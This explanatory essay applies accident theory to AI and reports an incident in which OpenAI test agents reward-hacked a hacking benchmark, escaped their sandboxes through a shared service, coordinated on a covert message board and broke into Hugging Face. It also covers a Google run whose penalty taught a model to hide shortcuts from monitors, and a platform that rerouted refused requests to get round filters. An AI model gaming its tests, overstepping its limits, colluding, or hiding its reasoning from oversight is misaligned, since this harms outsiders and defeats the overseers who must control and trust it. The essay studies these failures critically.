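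These organizations seemed to have found a way around Perrow's conflict between improvising and obeying. On a carrier, the formal hierarchy governs routine work, but when the deck gets busy, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor can stop a landing. In one well-known story, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His superiors sent the airborne planes to bases on land until someone found the tool, and commended him at a ceremony the next day.

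The Berkeley group chose organizations for their good records, and some of them may just have been lucky. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan examined the safety record of US nuclear weapons. It appeared excellent, since the United States had never had an accidental nuclear detonation or war, but he found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the military hastily turned a radar in New Jersey toward Cuba as an extra precaution. Its operators reported a missile launch because a satellite came over the horizon while someone was running a test tape of an attack. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained his findings better than the Berkeley group's did.

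Perrow's theory predicts that AI accidents will continue even at careful developers and become more common as developers connect more agents to shared systems. Many will begin during routine work. Extra layers of monitoring will prevent some accidents but cause others, so simpler systems and slower processes would help more.

The research on high reliability predicts large differences in safety between developers that use the same technology. The safest would let junior staff halt an experiment and would reward them for reporting mistakes. But the research also gives a reason to doubt that AI developers can match the Navy's reliability. Carrier crews practice the same landings thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, while AI developers replace their models every few months and may have to relearn some lessons.

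### When the faulty part has an aim

Engineers specified what the relief valve at Three Mile Island should do, so investigators could compare the valve with its design. Nobody specifies an AI model's behavior in this way. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The developer's intention affects the model only through the score, so training also strengthens unwanted behavior that scores well. Researchers call such behavior reward hacking.

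OpenAI gives an example in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. During training, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, reached the original and copied it. The grader rewarded the copy, which made similar behavior more likely. OpenAI meant to train the model to write software, but it was also training it to get around obstacles.

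This is one way a model can become misaligned. A model can have an unintended aim without having feelings or consciousness. It only has to steer toward some result and try another route when the first is blocked, which a mechanical fault such as a stuck valve does not do.

Safety calculations usually assume that parts fail at random, but an agent trying to get past a barrier may look for the barrier's weakest point. Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. If 10,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent, and with 30,000 it is 95 percent. If the successful agent can tell the others how, they can all get out.

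In an AI accident, the AI may act purposefully in a way that no person intended. The human mistake might be rewarding the wrong behavior, connecting the wrong systems or misjudging an alarm. The resulting harm can look like a planned crime, and a victim investigating it may reasonably assume that a person was behind it.

### What OpenAI switched off

The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. It had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, because a model that refused the tasks would appear less capable than it was. It also let some agents work much longer than its products allow, to find the limits of their ability.

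Two models took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, a research prototype that it never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller role.

OpenAI had good reasons to turn off the classifiers, but other protections were missing too. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account OpenAI published the same day, acknowledges that the company was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. These programs read the reasoning a model writes as it works and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI already used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. A monitor that only watches would not have lowered the models' scores, so the need for accurate measurements does not explain why none was running. OpenAI's technical report says only that the company's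 monitoring had historically focused on coding rather than research.

OpenAI relied on isolation instead. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer, to keep the agents from reaching one another or the internet. However, the agents shared an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. They escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it. They then entered Hugging Face by using login credentials that people had left exposed online and by exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

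The shared service was the kind of common weakness that Perrow warned about. OpenAI had one barrier between the agents and the internet and another between the agents themselves, and both barriers depended on that service. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but only against the threat as it understood it at the time.

### What people saw and when

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to an alert on June 27. OpenAI's two accounts give this sequence:

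| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
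| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken control of the shared service | They took it offline, closed the known flaws and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | The rebuilt service was running | They restarted the tests |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | They asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led to evidence connecting OpenAI's agents with the break-in | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

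The agents regained internet access on July 8, the day after the tests restarted, and first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. OpenAI's alert came on July 19, eleven days after the agents regained access and eight days after they first ran those commands. According to OpenAI, the monitors it has since installed would have called its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

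OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack either. Most of the agents involved shut down together early on July 12, probably because of an unexpected outside process, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Both conclusions come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

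The decision on June 27 is the hardest to excuse. OpenAI's responders had correctly traced the activity to agents that were using a forbidden message board and moving through the network, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood what was happening. The responders had two weeks before the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face. The early part of the incident therefore looks more like a failure to act on information than a system accident. OpenAI says that some of the early signals should have triggered a faster response.

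The July 5 response is easier to understand. The security team found a compromised service and repaired it, as it might have after an attack by human hackers. But the repair did not change the agents' behavior. OpenAI had trained the research prototype while agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. When the prototype's agents lost that board, they found another way to make one. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or how much it mattered, although others at OpenAI had seen it.

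The later stages fit Perrow's theory better. Less than 13 hours after running their first command on a Hugging Face server, the agents controlled several groups of the company's servers. Several unknown flaws combined with a message board that nobody had designed, and even the investigators found parts of the incident hard to follow. One of them called it "a major warning shot" in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

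### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of the research prototype, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attack began with tasks that the agents could not solve. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of them may be impossible, and OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent, so an agent that could not solve its task legitimately looked for another way to pass.

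The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found each answer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They looked there for records of other test runs that could help them fool the scorer.

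The agents were wrong about how OpenAI's version of the scorer worked. It checked only the answer, so they could have received full marks by submitting what they already had, without attacking another company.

The instructions told the agents to use only the intended method, and their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task, so it is hard to describe the attack as simple obedience to a badly written instruction. Some agents refused to take part, while others hesitated and then gave in to group pressure. One wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorization. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in.

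The agents broke into Hugging Face's computers to pass a test, not to hurt the company. OpenAI wanted to find out how good its models were at hacking, and it did learn something about that from the break-in, but it would never have chosen to learn it that way. Neither OpenAI nor anyone using its models intended the break-in, so it counts as an accident even though the agents acted deliberately.

These findings have some limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze most of the records, although other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They say the copies they used made errors and may have described the agents too charitably. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they note every removal that was important to their conclusions.

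The investigation covered the agents' behavior but not OpenAI's response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside team to look only at events from July 7 to 13. The investigators give June 26 as the formal starting date, but nearly all their data came from July 7 or later. Most of what the public knows about the decisions of late May and June therefore comes from OpenAI itself. The investigation also did not cover how training produced the behavior. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for independent investigations that would cover such causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior.

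### Was OpenAI in a hurry?

Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a deadline, a competitor or pressure from managers to keep the tests running. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether any of these played a part. In its suit, California blames a culture that puts growth first, but no court has yet tested that claim.

Some of the facts suggest that OpenAI acted in haste. It restarted the tests two days after opening a security incident, before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. It was also developing its next model, Astra, so a delay in research could have put it behind competitors. After the break-in, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It said this work came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". A company that expects such costs has an incentive not to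 look for reasons to stop.

But people could have made the same decisions without any commercial pressure. The on-call staff may have thought the agents' misbehavior was roughly what a hacking test was meant to produce. The security team may have restarted the tests believing it had fixed the problem. The prototype was not a product awaiting release, and the test was meant to make OpenAI's models safer. Stopping for a week would presumably have disrupted OpenAI's work much less than the pause that followed.

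For now, commercial haste is a plausible but unproven cause of the break-in. Proving it would require records from the time, such as a June 27 message arguing that a pause would delay a model, or a record of a decision to leave out monitoring because it used too much computing power. The suit may force OpenAI to produce such records. If they show that nobody considered the schedule, the break-in would be a poor example of competition causing an accident.

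### Google's mistaken penalty

Google disclosed a quieter failure in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied that penalty to its written reasoning. The penalty should have made the model more honest in its work, but it mainly taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts.

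*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

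If those signs accurately track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its behavior was getting worse.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The run was small and was not part of training any model that Google released, so the size of the effect could differ in a larger run.

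This could happen without anyone at Google being greedy or reckless. Penalizing shortcuts and reading a model's reasoning are both sensible safeguards. When Google accidentally connected them, penalizing shortcuts made reading the reasoning less reliable, which is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind. A developer might not notice the problem, because the model would seem to be doing what the developer wanted.

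Since the break-in, OpenAI has required chain-of-thought monitoring for tests and training runs in which its more capable models use tools. The monitors detect the cheating in the July records so well in hindsight because the agents wrote openly about it. If OpenAI made Google's mistake, the monitors might miss agents that behaved just as badly but wrote less about it. OpenAI is also adding isolation that does not depend on what agents write, so it would still help if the monitors failed.

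OpenAI has adopted a rule that, after the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The Berkeley researchers would probably recognize this rule from aircraft carriers. On June 27, by contrast, the test continued because nobody had decided that it needed to stop.

### Would a careful monopolist be safe?

A developer with no competitors would still have to train its models with imperfect scores and test dangerous abilities, sometimes with safeguards turned off. Its staff would still make mistakes in code. It could just as easily have misapplied a penalty, as Google did, or used a shared service with flaws that neither it nor the software's maker knew about, as OpenAI did.

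The older cases also suggest that removing competition is not enough to prevent accidents. Three Mile Island belonged to a regulated utility that did not have to compete for customers. But the California utility that the Berkeley group admired did not have to compete for customers either, and neither the Navy nor air traffic control had commercial rivals. Freedom from competition may make it easier to spend heavily on training and spare staff and to accept delays, but an organization still has to choose to do so.

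Competition can raise the risk of accidents by making each model more dangerous and by leading developers to build models faster. As an invented example, suppose a careful developer has a 5 percent chance of a serious accident per model, and a hurried one has a 10 percent chance. Over ten models, the careful developer has a 40 percent chance of at least one serious accident, and the hurried one has a 65 percent chance. If the careful developer builds only five models in the same period, its chance falls to 23 percent.

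In this example, competition accounts for most of the hurried developer's risk over the period, but a careful monopolist still has almost a one in four chance of a serious accident. If the monopolist eventually builds all ten models and learns nothing, its risk also rises to 40 percent. Going slowly helps most if the developer uses the time to understand its last failure before building something more capable.

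After the break-in, OpenAI held back its largest training run while it checked its safeguards and looked for better evidence that its models were aligned. A monopolist would have its clearest advantage here, because it could wait until it had that evidence. OpenAI has to decide how long to wait while other companies keep training their models.

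## Whether accident is a greater danger than deliberate harm

A patient developer with no rivals could still have a serious accident, and someone could deliberately use a perfectly obedient model to do terrible harm. The claim that accidents are the main danger from AI therefore needs evidence about both accidents and deliberate harm.

### What the incident records count

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field.

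An automated classifier labeled 988 of the incidents by intent: 560 (57 percent) were unintentional, 416 (42 percent) were intentional, and 12 were unclear. But researchers at the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog of AI risks that supplied the categories, report that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share of incidents involving fraud and scams grew, while the share involving systems that didn't work well enough fell.

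These categories do not quite match the distinction between accident and misuse. The classifier counts harm as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, which could include a side effect that a company foresaw and accepted. More importantly, few of the accidents are the kind that people in the AI safety debate fear. The database puts 261 incidents under failures and limitations of AI systems, and 253 of those involve a system that was not capable or reliable enough for its job. That leaves at most eight for everything else under that heading, including models that pursue their own aims.

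Accidents during testing are also nearly absent, with only 22 of the 988 incidents happening before a system was in use. Tests can still harm outsiders, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Developers seldom have to publish what goes wrong in their laboratories, and California alleges that OpenAI kept most of its own cases secret.

The totals depend on how people look for incidents. Human editors review each submission to the AI Incident Database, and its coverage favors English-language news and conspicuous cases. The OECD's monitor automatically searches news in many languages. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's six-month average was 326 incidents a month, nearly eleven times the database's monthly rate for 2025. The 55 percent rise from 2024 to 2025 also doesn't show that AI became more dangerous to use, since people used it much more.

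Even a complete list would be a poor guide to the worst events. For example, a type of accident that is usually trivial but kills a million people one time in 10,000 would kill 100 people per case on average, which is worse than nearly anything in the database. Yet a record of 560 such accidents would have about a 95 percent chance of containing no catastrophe. Anyone who ranked dangers by counting cases would probably put this one near the bottom.

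### How experts rank the dangers

Because events that have not happened yet can't be counted, researchers ask people who study them instead. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

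The experts considered 24 types of risk, and each rated the severity only of those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments continue as they are, and once on the assumption that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average chances of catastrophe for the risks that matter most here:

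| Type of risk | Current practices | Practical efforts to reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Misalignment was not among the top five.

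Deliberate harm seems to rank slightly above accident, since weapons and cyberattacks score 21 percent and misalignment about 17. But the margin of error for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15 to 27.5 percent, so the order could easily be different. The top category, dangerous capabilities, doesn't settle the question either, because Saeri and colleagues define it to include harm from malicious people, misaligned models and malfunctions.

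Competitive dynamics is even harder to rank because it is a cause of harm. The experts were rating the danger that a race would lead developers to release unsafe systems. If a company rushed out a misaligned model that then caused a catastrophe, the same event could count toward three rows of the table. The 16.6 percent figure does suggest that these experts take the argument about racing seriously. They also expect practical efforts to reduce this risk more than any other, from about 17 percent to 7 percent.

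The numbers may be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting, and that worried experts may be more willing to answer such a survey. But all of the experts answered before the break-in at Hugging Face, which might have led some of them to raise their estimates for misalignment.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that "catastrophe" covers both a wave of cyberattacks that cost $100 billion and an AI that killed everyone. Deliberate harm could be the more likely cause of the smaller disaster, and accident the more likely cause of the larger one. Very few people want human extinction, and groups with apocalyptic ambitions, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, are rare. A misaligned AI could cause extinction without anyone wanting it. This is the best reason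 to put accident first, but it applies only to the very worst outcomes, since plenty of people will harm others for money, military advantage or power.

### What people have tried to do with Claude

Some of the most detailed evidence about such people comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on abuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they show what some users attempt but not how often.

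One group, which Anthropic connects with Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security software had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until the software no longer detected it. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. A cell in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude to develop software for guided weapons, with one writing code, another doing research and another checking the code. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

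The five biological cases are more ambiguous:

- Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute.
- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt a highly lethal bird flu to mammals. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company thinks that their help was mostly clerical.
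- Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The filters allowed it because the project aimed to weaken the virus.
- Two other researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins, largely for stated medical purposes.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. The same experiment can help make a vaccine or a weapon, and a scientist may not know which an employer intends. Thousands of researchers worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, and most believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The distinction between accident and misuse does not hold here. If a virus escaped from a laboratory that was making it more dangerous, the leak would be an accident even if the laboratory belonged to a weapons program, as the one at Sverdlovsk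 did.

Some evidence also suggests that AI gives would-be attackers less help than people fear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is much better evidence than a written test of what a model knows, because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text.

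But the trial tested people without training, while the researchers in Anthropic's report were working scientists, who need different help and can make better use of it. The models have also improved. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. For now, the case for putting misuse first is much stronger for cyberattacks, which are already happening, than for biological weapons, though a single successful biological attack could be far worse.

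Anthropic has an interest in how people read its report. As WDBO noted, the company published it two days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, while preparing to sell shares to the public. A report about misuse presents the developer as guarding against harm by others, whereas an accident would raise questions about the developer's own conduct. This interest is no reason to think the cases are false, and Anthropic admits in the report that it failed to stop several of them.

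### Using AI to seize power

Most discussion of misuse is about customers, but the leaders of an AI developer or a government could also use AI deliberately to do harm. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider how a small group might use AI to take over a country. In the past, coup leaders needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and many attempts failed because soldiers or officials refused. AI that could do their work would remove the need for their cooperation.

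Davidson and colleagues describe several ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone inside a developer could train models to be secretly loyal to them, and the army and government might then adopt those models without knowing. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers check models for hidden loyalties and that no small group have sole access to the strongest systems.

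Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on motive and ability. The motive is common, but ability depends on how much human work AI can replace and whether other people would have systems good enough to resist. The Delphi experts' 18 percent for power centralization supports the argument only loosely, because that category also covers an unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

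This danger complicates the usual remedies for racing. Limiting the number of competitors, as Dziuda suggests, would reduce the pressure to hurry, but fewer companies would then control the strongest models. A careful monopolist might have fewer accidents than five racing companies but be much more dangerous if its leaders wanted power. People who worry mainly about accidents may therefore favor concentrating AI development, while people who worry about coups may want to spread it out. Outside evaluators with lasting access to a developer could help with both problems by checking for hidden loyalties as well as weak safeguards.

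### How a race helps people who mean harm

Competition can increase the risk of misuse as well as accidents, for some of the same reasons. Developers need time to find out how criminals could use a new model and to build filters to prevent it. Strict filters also annoy legitimate customers, who may switch to a company with looser ones.

In the chikungunya case, for example, the virologists used a platform that gave them covert access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developers knew that Claude's refusals bothered their customers, so they built a mechanism that passed refused requests to a competitor's model. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator was back within days. It then changed the platform to send biology questions straight to more permissive models, and tested that none of the sensitive ones reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the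 code, because the developers had described the task as preventing unnecessary refusals.

When users can move between models this easily, the least careful developer largely determines how well everyone is protected. As a hypothetical example, suppose five developers each block 95 percent of dangerous requests and their filters fail independently. Someone who tries all five has a 23 percent chance of getting help. If one of the five blocks only half of such requests, the chance rises to 59 percent. If the other four then spent heavily to raise their rates to 99 percent, the chance would fall only to 52 percent.

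A company in this position gains little from caution and may lose customers because of it, as a New York garage did when it failed a car that a neighboring garage would have passed. A rule that raised the worst developer's filters to 95 percent would do far more good than anything the best four could do alone. Open-weight models are a harder case, because anyone can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall the models once they are released.

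Fear of misuse can also make the race worse. The possibility that a hostile government will use AI for war or repression is one of the main arguments for staying ahead of it, and therefore for accepting a higher risk of accidents. So the two dangers do not compete in the way the usual claim implies. Slower development with shared safeguards would reduce both, although a country that slowed down alone might be more exposed to deliberate attack.

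### What it means to state the odds

Staff at some developers have said how likely they think a disaster is. Knowingly taking that risk is the hardest of the three degrees of blunder to excuse.

The best-known estimate is Hubinger's, which puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to have a plan for aligning superintelligence, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. His colleague Samuel Marks said that extinction or something similarly bad could come within the next few years. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that models are learning to game their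 grading.

According to GDN Online, Hubinger called the danger from existing models "low" and did not explain how a later one might kill everyone. Other estimates vary widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions odds of 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes far higher, while Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly 3 percent for the whole century. All of these are personal judgments, with no record of past extinctions to check them against. However, judging someone's conduct means considering what that person believed as well as what was true.

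Criminal law has a vocabulary for this. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on, distinguishes four grades of fault:

| Grade | Attitude to the harm | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants to cause it | A terrorist uses a model to start an epidemic |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain of causing it | A company sells a system that it is sure will kill some of its users |
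| Recklessness | Knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway | A company believes a test could cause a disaster and runs it without good reason |
| Negligence | Should have noticed such a risk but did not | A company overlooks a danger that a careful developer would have seen |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a reasonable or law-abiding person would behave. The grades apply to crimes, and California's suit against OpenAI is civil, but they are a useful guide to how much blame a disaster would deserve.

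The insiders dread the outcome, so causing it isn't their purpose, and even a 20 percent chance is far from the practical certainty that knowledge requires. Negligence means overlooking a danger, so it doesn't fit either, at least for the people who have stated the odds. That leaves recklessness, if the risk was substantial and unjustified.

A 10 percent chance is surely substantial. If a disaster would kill eight billion people, each percentage point of risk represents 80 million expected deaths, so even a company responsible for a small part of the danger is taking a very large risk. Recklessness can also be a serious crime. Under the code, a reckless killing is murder if it shows extreme indifference to the value of human life. In 1946, Pennsylvania's highest court upheld the murder conviction of a teenager who had shot a friend in a version of Russian roulette without meaning to kill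 him.

But the teenager gambled in a single moment, by pulling a trigger, while a developer's gamble is spread over many decisions. If 100 training runs and releases contributed equally to a 10 percent danger, each would carry a risk of about a tenth of a percent. Every one of those decisions might look reasonable to the people making it. Hubinger's estimate covers the whole industry, so it does not show that any particular decision at Anthropic was reckless.

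Hubinger's beliefs are also not automatically Anthropic's, and a jury would want to know what the people who approved a model had thought. Marks's remark that senior employees are the most concerned could therefore matter a great deal, because if he is right, the people with the most power to act on the fear are the ones who feel it most.

Under these grades of fault, an executive who has considered the danger and says so could be accused of recklessness, while one who never considered it is merely negligent. Lawyers might therefore advise a company to stop its staff from estimating the odds, and the public would lose the warning. Courts can limit this by treating people who deliberately avoid learning about a danger as if they had known.

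A disaster after such warnings would still be a blunder in the sense that none of the decision-makers wanted it. But it would have little in common with a slip such as OpenAI's flipped reward sign. It would be more like a drunk driver killing someone despite wanting to get home safely.

### The defense that someone worse would do it

Whether the gamble was reckless depends mostly on whether it was justified. A surgeon who performs an operation with a 10 percent risk of death is not reckless if the patient would otherwise probably die. Defenders of the companies that describe the danger most openly usually argue that if those companies abstained, less careful developers would lead and everyone would be in more danger.

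The defense is coherent and could be true. Suppose the chance of disaster is 12 percent if a careful company stays out and 10 percent if it takes part. Its participation then makes everyone safer, even though it is helping to build something with a 10 percent chance of killing them. It would be reasonable for the company to accept that risk and for the public to be horrified by it.

Nobody can observe whether the chance of disaster without the company would really be 12 percent. A company that enters a race also gives its rivals a reason to hurry, attracts investment to the field and makes discoveries that others copy. If the chance without it would have been 9 percent, the company would still see a dangerous race with less careful rivals. And if five companies each stay in because they consider themselves the most careful, at least four are wrong.

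The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work with more zeal. Williams thought a utilitarian would have to tell George to take the job, and that this left out what it means for a person to work against his deepest commitments.

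Even someone who thinks George should accept has a reason to doubt the AI companies' version of the argument. George does good by being slower than the person he replaces. A frontier developer can influence the field only by staying near the front, so it has to work about as fast as the rivals it fears, though it may test and release its models more carefully.

At most, the defense justifies taking part, not every risk a company takes once it has joined. A developer that claims to be the careful one also gives others reason to check its precautions. In his column *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’*, MacInnes reports that Anthropic answered the September warnings by saying that its models have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". He adds that it had refused to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. It may have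 had a good reason, but if outsiders can't test the safeguards, they have to take the central premise of the defense on trust.

The Model Penal Code also allows people to break the law to prevent a greater evil. But people who recklessly created the situation that forced them to choose can't use this justification against a charge of recklessness. Critics could apply the same reasoning to the companies, which point to a race they helped to start. Anthropic has a better answer than OpenAI because it was founded after the race had begun. But it has become one of the leaders, and it would be hard to argue now that it isn't helping to keep the race going.

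The surgeon's defense also depends on the patient's consent. Nobody has asked the eight billion people who would share the risk from AI, and many of them would gain little from a company's success. Consent on that scale could come only through governments, and a company that wants the public to share responsibility for the risk would have to accept that the public might refuse. The need for consent is one reason to believe that companies are sincere when they ask for regulation. MacInnes is suspicious of those requests, because the industry has also supported American efforts to persuade other countries to regulate AI lightly.

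### Recklessness without superintelligence

Some critics think the developers are behaving recklessly, but that the catastrophe the developers fear is imaginary. Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. The speed of AI progress in 2026 makes this forecast hard to accept, but his criticism of the developers' conduct doesn't depend on it.

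Newport thinks that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. He calls OpenAI's July experiments reckless and negligent, and compares them to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a highway, hoping one will finish a course without crashing. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" in the near future, and considers all of it avoidable.

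His two adjectives describe different faults. The experiments were reckless if the people in charge understood that agents might get out and attack someone, and negligent if they should have understood this but did not. The on-call staff who let the test continue on June 27 knew that agents were already moving through the network, which is some evidence for recklessness. The leaders who restarted the tests in July did not know about the message board, so negligence fits them better.

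Even if superintelligence is impossible, the insiders' statements show their attitude to risk. Someone who points a gun at a stranger, believing there is a one in ten chance that it is loaded, and pulls the trigger has done something terrible even if the gun is empty. Newport draws nearly this conclusion. He finally became convinced that governments must intervene because Anthropic's employees seemed willing to run such a risk.

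He disagrees with the economists about the cause. He grants that OpenAI may have wanted impressive results before selling shares to the public, but conversations with sources connected to the companies have convinced him that a commitment to futurist ideas drives much of the companies' worst behavior. His sources are anonymous, and OpenAI says that it ran the July test to decide which safeguards its models needed. The two motives are also hard to separate in companies whose investors are paying for the same future that their researchers believe in. The difference still matters when choosing a remedy, because higher damages or a smaller prize should restrain people motivated by money but may do little to restrain those who think they are saving the world.
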